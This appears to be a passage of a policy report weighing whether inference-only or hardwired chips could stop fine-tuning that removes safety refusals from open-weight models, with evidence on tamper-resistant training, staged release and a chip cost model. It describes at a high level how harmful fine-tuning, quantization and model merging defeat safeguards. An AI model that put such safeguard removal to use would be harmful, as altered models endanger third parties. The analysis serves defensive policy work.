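The damage to useful abilities seems to have been small. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, just below Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. However, the company compared the filtered and unfiltered versions only on hacking, so it is unclear how much better the unfiltered version would have done at ordinary programming. It also didn't measure how much fine-tuning would restore the lost hacking skill.

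Z.ai's work suggests that a well-equipped organisation could restore a missing capability through fine-tuning. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company made GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. Vonk describes a test on 100 pieces of open-source software in which GLM-5.2 never achieved full control of a program. GLM-5.3 did so in 4% of cases, close to the 6% of Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had alarmed security experts in April. This fine-tuning was much larger in scale than ordinary safeguard removal, so few misusers could copy it. But one well-funded group could, and others could then download its model.

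### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also train a finished model further to make harmful fine-tuning less effective. Some methods remove dangerous knowledge from the model, and others simulate a fine-tuning attack during training and adjust the weights to reduce its effect.

The developers of these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues report that when independent researchers attack the methods, the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps and many fail within dozens. Methods that survive repeated rounds of fine-tuning tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. The defended models in *TamperBench* also fared badly.

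Slow training hardware would help such a method as it helps filtering, by making each step take longer. But a few hundred steps are so few that a misuser with a slow chip could often just wait. Blocking weight changes altogether would be far more effective than slowing them down, and a device that blocked them would not need the special training.

Fine-tuning is only one kind of tampering. Casper and colleagues list others that can weaken a model's safety, including merging it with another model and quantization, and say that researchers have not yet thoroughly tested tamper-resistant training against them. Quantization matters for hardwired chips because their designers round the weights heavily. A manufacturer should therefore check that the rounded model still refuses harmful requests before making the chips.

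As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of harmful fine-tuning before release.

### Staged and withheld release

Withholding the weights protects a model from fine-tuning on other people's machines, whatever chips those people own. Inference-only hardware adds little protection beyond that, except where customers insist on running the model themselves.

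The best evidence that delay is worthwhile comes from Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. About five months after its announcement, GLM-5.3 came close to matching it. On a test of building complete attacks on the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome, Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 in 50. The restricted release gave defenders time to look for flaws before attackers had a comparable tool, though it didn't stop the ability from spreading.

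Chinese developers have tried shorter delays. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, August 2026) reported that Z.ai was limiting GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled environments. By the end of September, anyone could download it. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services for 12 days before publishing the weights. Delays this short let a developer catch obvious problems but give everyone else little time to prepare.

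A locked or sealed device could be an extra stage between keeping a model on the developer's servers and publishing it in full. Outsiders could use the model offline, and the developer could collect reports of jailbreaks before making a release it can't reverse. Casper and colleagues consider locking a model to particular hardware for this purpose. They think the need for specialised, secure equipment would be a serious barrier, especially for smaller developers, and that the approach could at best improve safety in niche applications.

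### Deterring people with little skill or money

Supporters of a hardware limit can accept all of this and still argue that it would stop people who give up easily. Someone who impulsively seeks dangerous advice may try the assistant in a car or on a phone, find that its refusals hold, and stop there. If that person would otherwise have followed a simple guide to altering the assistant, the limit has prevented a harm, though it would not have stopped a professional criminal.

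MacCarthy similarly defends incomplete legal barriers. Governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people break the law, and MacCarthy thinks a ban on dangerous open-weight models could work too, since most people would need a download site or a cloud company to obtain or run them. The ban would push the models underground and make them unattractive to ordinary users. This argument is about banning models, but it applies to chips to the extent that inconvenience alone changes what people do.

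According to Saxe, hackers who used closed models had to hide their intentions from companies that could watch them and might expose them later. Saxe believes this risk helped limit their use of AI agents for about nine months, until GLM-5.2 let them work in private. This is one commentator's judgement, and Saxe gives no count of the hackers involved. A sealed device running offline would also lack the monitoring Saxe describes, so the example supports central control of a model better than it supports restricted chips.

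No published study appears to estimate how many misusers a hardware limit would deter. The indirect evidence is about cost, and it is mixed. A bill of $1,200 or the need for eight data-centre GPUs would put off many individuals. But people with the least skill and money are also the least likely to fine-tune a model themselves. A training limit on their own device would not stop them from downloading a small altered model or trying another prompt, which are their easiest options.

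How many people the limit deters therefore depends mostly on what they do when one device blocks them. A manufacturer could learn something about this by selling otherwise identical devices with and without the limit and comparing how much misuse is discovered. But this comparison would miss people who gave up on the locked device and found an altered model elsewhere.

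## The economics of specialized chips

A hardware limit can deter misuse only if companies make the hardware and customers buy it. Chipmakers are already spending billions of dollars on inference chips, although no safety rule requires them to. They want speed and lower running costs, so they leave out training features when that saves money and keep them when they help sell the chip.

### The money going into inference chips

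On 24 December 2025, NVIDIA agreed to a non-exclusive licence for the technology behind Groq's Language Processing Unit (LPU). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reported that NVIDIA would build Groq's design into its own products. The Groq 3 LPU followed in March. Groq announced that it would stay independent and keep operating its cloud service, while its founder, its president and other staff moved to NVIDIA.

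News reports put the price of NVIDIA's deal with Groq at $20 billion, a figure that Alex Davis, the head of a firm that had invested in Groq, gave to CNBC, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025). NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* gives a total of $17 billion, with $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year. NVIDIA bought no customer contracts, existing products or shares in Groq. It valued the technology at $2.5 billion, based on what it would cost to recreate, and expects it to be useful for five years. It recorded another $14.4 billion as goodwill, mainly for the staff and the future development of the technology. Investors had earlier valued Groq at nearly $7 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025).

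AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it would buy Taalas, the maker of the hardwired HC1, and completed the purchase on 17 November. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) cites AMD's quarterly report for a price of about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional. Taalas had raised $219 million from investors, according to *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격* (권, 2026).

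AMD expects demand to keep moving towards inference. In July, *AMD says AI shift to inference and agents will reshape data centers* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company saw demand shifting from training to inference, AI agents and robotics. In August, AMD forecast that the market for AI accelerators in data centres would reach about $1.4 trillion by 2030 (Millward, 2026, *AMD Q2 Earnings*). AMD has an interest in a high forecast, and the total includes GPUs that can train models, so the forecast is weak evidence of demand for chips that can't train them.

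The large cloud companies and AI developers also use specialized chips, but mostly ones that can still train, such as Amazon's Inferentia. Meta worked with AMD on a version of the MI450 tuned to Meta's workloads, but the chip is still a GPU, according to Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026). Meta has also committed to buying an initial gigawatt's worth of AMD's Instinct GPUs, according to an AMD filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. In return, Meta can earn up to 160 million AMD shares as it buys more.

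Companies are therefore making inference accelerators without a safety rule requiring them to. Demand for hardwired chips is much less certain because their cost depends heavily on how long customers want the same model.

### What a token costs

The cost of generating a token is a share of the chip's design and manufacturing costs plus the cost of the electricity used.

$$c = \frac{D/n + U}{r\,b\,L} + E$$

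Here c is the cost per token, D is the cost of designing the chip, n is the number of chips made from that design, and U is the cost of making and installing one chip. The denominator, rbL, is the number of tokens the chip generates during its useful life, where r is its speed in tokens per second, b is the share of the time it is busy, and L is its life in seconds. E is the cost of electricity per token.

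A GPU can switch to a new model when people stop using the old one, but a hardwired chip's useful life ends when nobody wants its model any more, even if the circuits would work for another ten years. Hardwiring can lower U and E and raise r, but it limits L to the life of one model.

The next table compares a card like the HC1 with a large data-centre GPU running the same 8-billion-weight model. Taalas supplied the speed and power figures for the HC1, and Futurum reports that 24 people developed it for roughly $30 million. The other inputs are assumptions, chosen as plausible round numbers.

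| Input | Hardwired card | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Design cost | $30 million, spread over 10,000 cards (number assumed) | Included in the price |
| Cost per card, with its share of the server | $3,000 (assumed) | $40,000 (assumed) |
| Speed | 17,000 tokens a second | 20,000 tokens a second across many users (assumed) |
| Share of the time busy | Half (assumed) | Half (assumed) |
| Power, with a share of the server | 250 watts | 1,000 watts (assumed) |
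| Electricity price per kilowatt-hour | $0.10 (assumed) | $0.10 (assumed) |
| Useful life | As long as the model | Five years (assumed) |

A GPU can serve many people at once, which makes each of them wait longer but greatly increases the total number of tokens. Taalas claimed in February that the HC1 was 73 times as fast as NVIDIA's H200, according to SiliconANGLE, but that comparison is for a single user, so it does not by itself show that the GPU's assumed speed is too high. The five-year life falls within the two to seven years over which NVIDIA writes off its own equipment.

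With these inputs, the GPU generates about 1.6 trillion tokens in five years, at 2.7 cents per million. The hardwired card costs $6,000, including its share of the design cost, and generates 268 billion tokens a year.

| Time the model stays in use on the card | Cost per million tokens | Compared with the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 4.5 cents | 69% more |
| One year | 2.3 cents | 15% less |
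| Two years | 1.2 cents | 57% less |
| Five years | 0.5 cents | 82% less |

The hardwired card breaks even after about ten months. It would be a bargain if customers wanted the same model for five years, but few language models stay in demand that long. Meta had released Llama 3.1 about 19 months before Taalas announced a chip with the model built in. Taalas says it needs two months to turn a model into a chip, so a model that its developer replaces after a year would have only ten months on the card, just enough to break even. Testing the model on GPUs before manufacture would shorten that time further.

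Electricity hardly affects the result, adding 0.04 cents per million tokens for the hardwired card and 0.14 cents for the GPU. Lower power use may still be valuable to a data centre that cannot get a larger electricity supply, because the centre could run more chips on the supply it has.

### How far the example can be trusted

The result depends most on the number of cards. Ten thousand cards, busy half the time, would generate about 7 trillion tokens a day, or almost 900 for every person on Earth. Demand for one small model could easily be lower. With only 1,000 cards, each would carry $30,000 of the design cost and take more than four and a half years to break even.

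Some of the assumptions probably overstate the hardwired card's cost per token. Much of the $30 million went toward developing a design that later models can reuse, so a second model should cost less. But even if the redesign were free, a card whose model lasted six months would be only 15% cheaper per token than the GPU, because the card would still be useless after that. The HC1 might also serve more than one user at a time, which would raise its total speed above 17,000 tokens a second.

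Other assumptions unfairly favor the hardwired card. The example prices the card at what it costs to make but the GPU at what a customer would pay. NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 75% for the second quarter of its fiscal year 2027, so making and delivering its products cost a quarter of what customers paid. At the same margin, a card that costs $3,000 to make would sell for $12,000, and a buyer would need about 20 months to break even. The example also treats every token as equally good, although Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimated that the HC1's coarse rounding makes its model perform only as well as a much smaller one.

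GPUs are improving too. NVIDIA says that leading inference companies cut their costs by up to 90% by running open-source models on its Blackwell GPUs. This is a vendor's best case, and some of the saving may come from the choice of models rather than the chips. But if a new GPU cost a tenth as much per token as the one in the example, it would generate a million tokens for about 0.3 cents, which is less than the hardwired card's cost per million tokens even over five years.

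Someone who has already bought hardwired cards has a strong financial incentive to keep an outdated model running as long as anyone will use it, because the purchase price is already spent and electricity costs only 0.04 cents per million tokens. This is bad for safety if people have discovered jailbreaks since the chips were made, because replacing the cards early means writing off hardware that still earns money.

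Buyers care about more than cost per token. Some may pay extra for very fast answers, for example in a voice assistant or a program that calls a model hundreds of times in a row. A company with a narrow, stable task might also keep the same model for years. These customers are the most likely to accept a chip that can't change its model, but they are only part of the market.

### Why customers and operators want flexibility

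Chipmakers and AI developers seem to expect some customers to pay for fine-tuning. OpenAI charges for it, AWS advertises it for Trainium, and Taalas promotes the HC1's support for adapters, although these examples don't show how much customers spend on it.

Adapters also help the manufacturer of a hardwired chip spread the design cost across customers. Suppose ten businesses each need 1,000 cards for a year and each want the model to behave somewhat differently. If each could load its own adapter, all ten could share one design, and a million tokens would cost 2.3 cents. If the chip accepted no adapters, each business would need its own design, and at $30 million per design, a million tokens would cost about 12 cents. Cheaper redesigns would narrow that gap, but the manufacturer would still have a strong reason to include an adapter path, which a strict safety limit would require it to remove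 or lock.

Data-centre operators have a similar reason to prefer hardware that can switch between tasks. Demand for inference rises and falls during the day, and a GPU not needed for inference can train or fine-tune a model. In the example, the GPU was idle half the time. If the operator filled that time with training work worth as much per hour as inference, inference would only have to cover half of the GPU's price, and the cost of a million tokens would fall from 2.7 to 1.4 cents. The hardwired card would then take about 20 months to break even instead of ten.

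Flexibility also protects an operator against a bad forecast. A company that buys too many GPUs for inference can use the extra ones for training, rent them out or sell them to someone with a different model. If it buys too many hardwired chips, it can offer them only to people who want the same model. Chips that could run any model but not train one would fall in between, because they would remain useful after a model change.

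AMD's own plans reflect this preference. AMD intends to add Taalas's technology to its accelerator designs and develop complete systems that combine it with Instinct GPUs. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, expects GPUs to keep most of the AI chip market because they can support new models, according to 권. Su also said no single kind of chip suits every job. AMD also has a partnership with Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips, and plans to include those chips in its own systems by the end of 2026.

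Futurum doubts that AMD will continue the HC1 in its present form. It suggests AMD may use Taalas's engineers and fast design process to tailor chips for large customers, perhaps by hardwiring one section of a GPU. The hardwired section would protect only the weights inside it, and the rest of the GPU could still train or run an altered model. Even if AMD still sold fully hardwired chips alongside GPUs, buyers would have training hardware in the same system, as NVIDIA's customers do with the Groq 3 LPU.

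### The GPUs already sold

New inference-only chips would have to compete with the GPUs that companies already own. Those GPUs can also train models, and they stay useful for inference long after faster GPUs replace them for training. Somala's *Ban the H20* reports that GPU computing power has grown about threefold every two years, while memory speed and capacity, which matter more for generating text, have grown only about 1.6-fold. A GPU one generation old might therefore deliver 60% to 70% of a current one's inference performance.

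An operator can therefore train on its newest GPUs and move the older ones to inference. The operator has already bought the old GPUs, so a new inference chip has to be cheap enough to justify replacing working hardware. In the example, a GPU whose price the owner has recovered costs 0.14 cents in electricity per million tokens, which is less than a new hardwired card would cost per million tokens even if its model lasted five years.

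The number of such GPUs is also growing quickly. NVIDIA's revenue for the quarter reached $96.2 billion, up 106% from a year earlier. The $17 billion for the Groq deal is about 16 days of revenue at that rate. NVIDIA (2026) said at its spring conference that it saw at least $1 trillion of demand through 2027 for two generations of products, Blackwell and Rubin. Some of this money pays for networking and other equipment, but most of the systems it buys will be able to fine-tune models well into the 2030s.

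Old GPUs eventually become cheap, and a data centre that replaces its GPUs may sell them or rent them out at a discount. Even if every chipmaker stopped selling training hardware to the public, people who wanted to remove a model's safeguards would have a large supply of second-hand GPUs for years.

### Efficient by design or restricted on purpose

Current specialized chips are designed for efficiency, so they lack training features only where omitting them makes inference faster or cheaper. A chip designed to prevent training would also have to omit features that cost little and attract customers, such as adapter support. It might need extra circuits to check signatures, and its manufacturer would have to turn away customers who wanted to change the model.

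NVIDIA designed the H20 for China to comply with American export rules, giving it less computing power than the H100 but more memory. Somala writes that it was up to 20% faster than the H100 at some inference work and cites an estimate that NVIDIA made more than a million of them in 2024. Buyers accepted a deliberate limit on computing power because the chip still did what they wanted. But they could also use it for fine-tuning, since its 96 GB of memory is twice what *QLoRA* needed to train an adapter for a 65-billion-weight model. The H20's commercial success is therefore not evidence that customers would accept a chip that blocks fine-tuning.

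In 2025, the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China. NVIDIA, which had designed the chip to comply with earlier export rules, took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). A company that built chips to satisfy a fine-tuning rule could suffer the same kind of loss if the government later tightened or dropped the rule.

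### Who would pay for a stricter chip

A stricter design may add fairly little direct cost. *AI Security Priorities* suggests a 10% limit on the slowdown from a secure weight module. If the hardwired card in the example slowed by that much, a million tokens would cost 2.5 cents instead of 2.3 after one year, still slightly less than on the GPU. Losing customers would raise the cost far more. If the stricter design cut sales from 10,000 cards to 1,000, a million tokens would cost about 12 cents.

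Buyers would pay higher prices and lose the ability to customise the model or use the chip for something else. Most of them don't intend any misuse. The main benefit would go to people who might otherwise be harmed by an altered model, who take no part in the sale. A chipmaker therefore can't easily charge for the protection, and a competitor could attract its customers by selling a similar chip without the limit.

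A developer that wants to place a secret model on a customer's premises is in a better position to pay. It would lose money if someone copied the weights, so it has a reason to protect them even if it does not consider misuse. It could subsidise the hardware or add the cost to the price of the model, and a bank that can't send its records to an outside server might accept the restrictions to get a model it couldn't otherwise use. But the developer's interests would not fully match the public's, because it would want to keep the weights secret but might still sell adapters to customers, with whatever checks it considered worth the expense.

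When a model's weights are published, neither the developer nor the customer has this reason to pay for restricted chips. The customer can run the same model on an ordinary GPU, and the developer has no secret to protect. A government could still require restricted chips, but the cost would fall mostly on honest customers, and someone determined to remove a model's safeguards could buy a used GPU.
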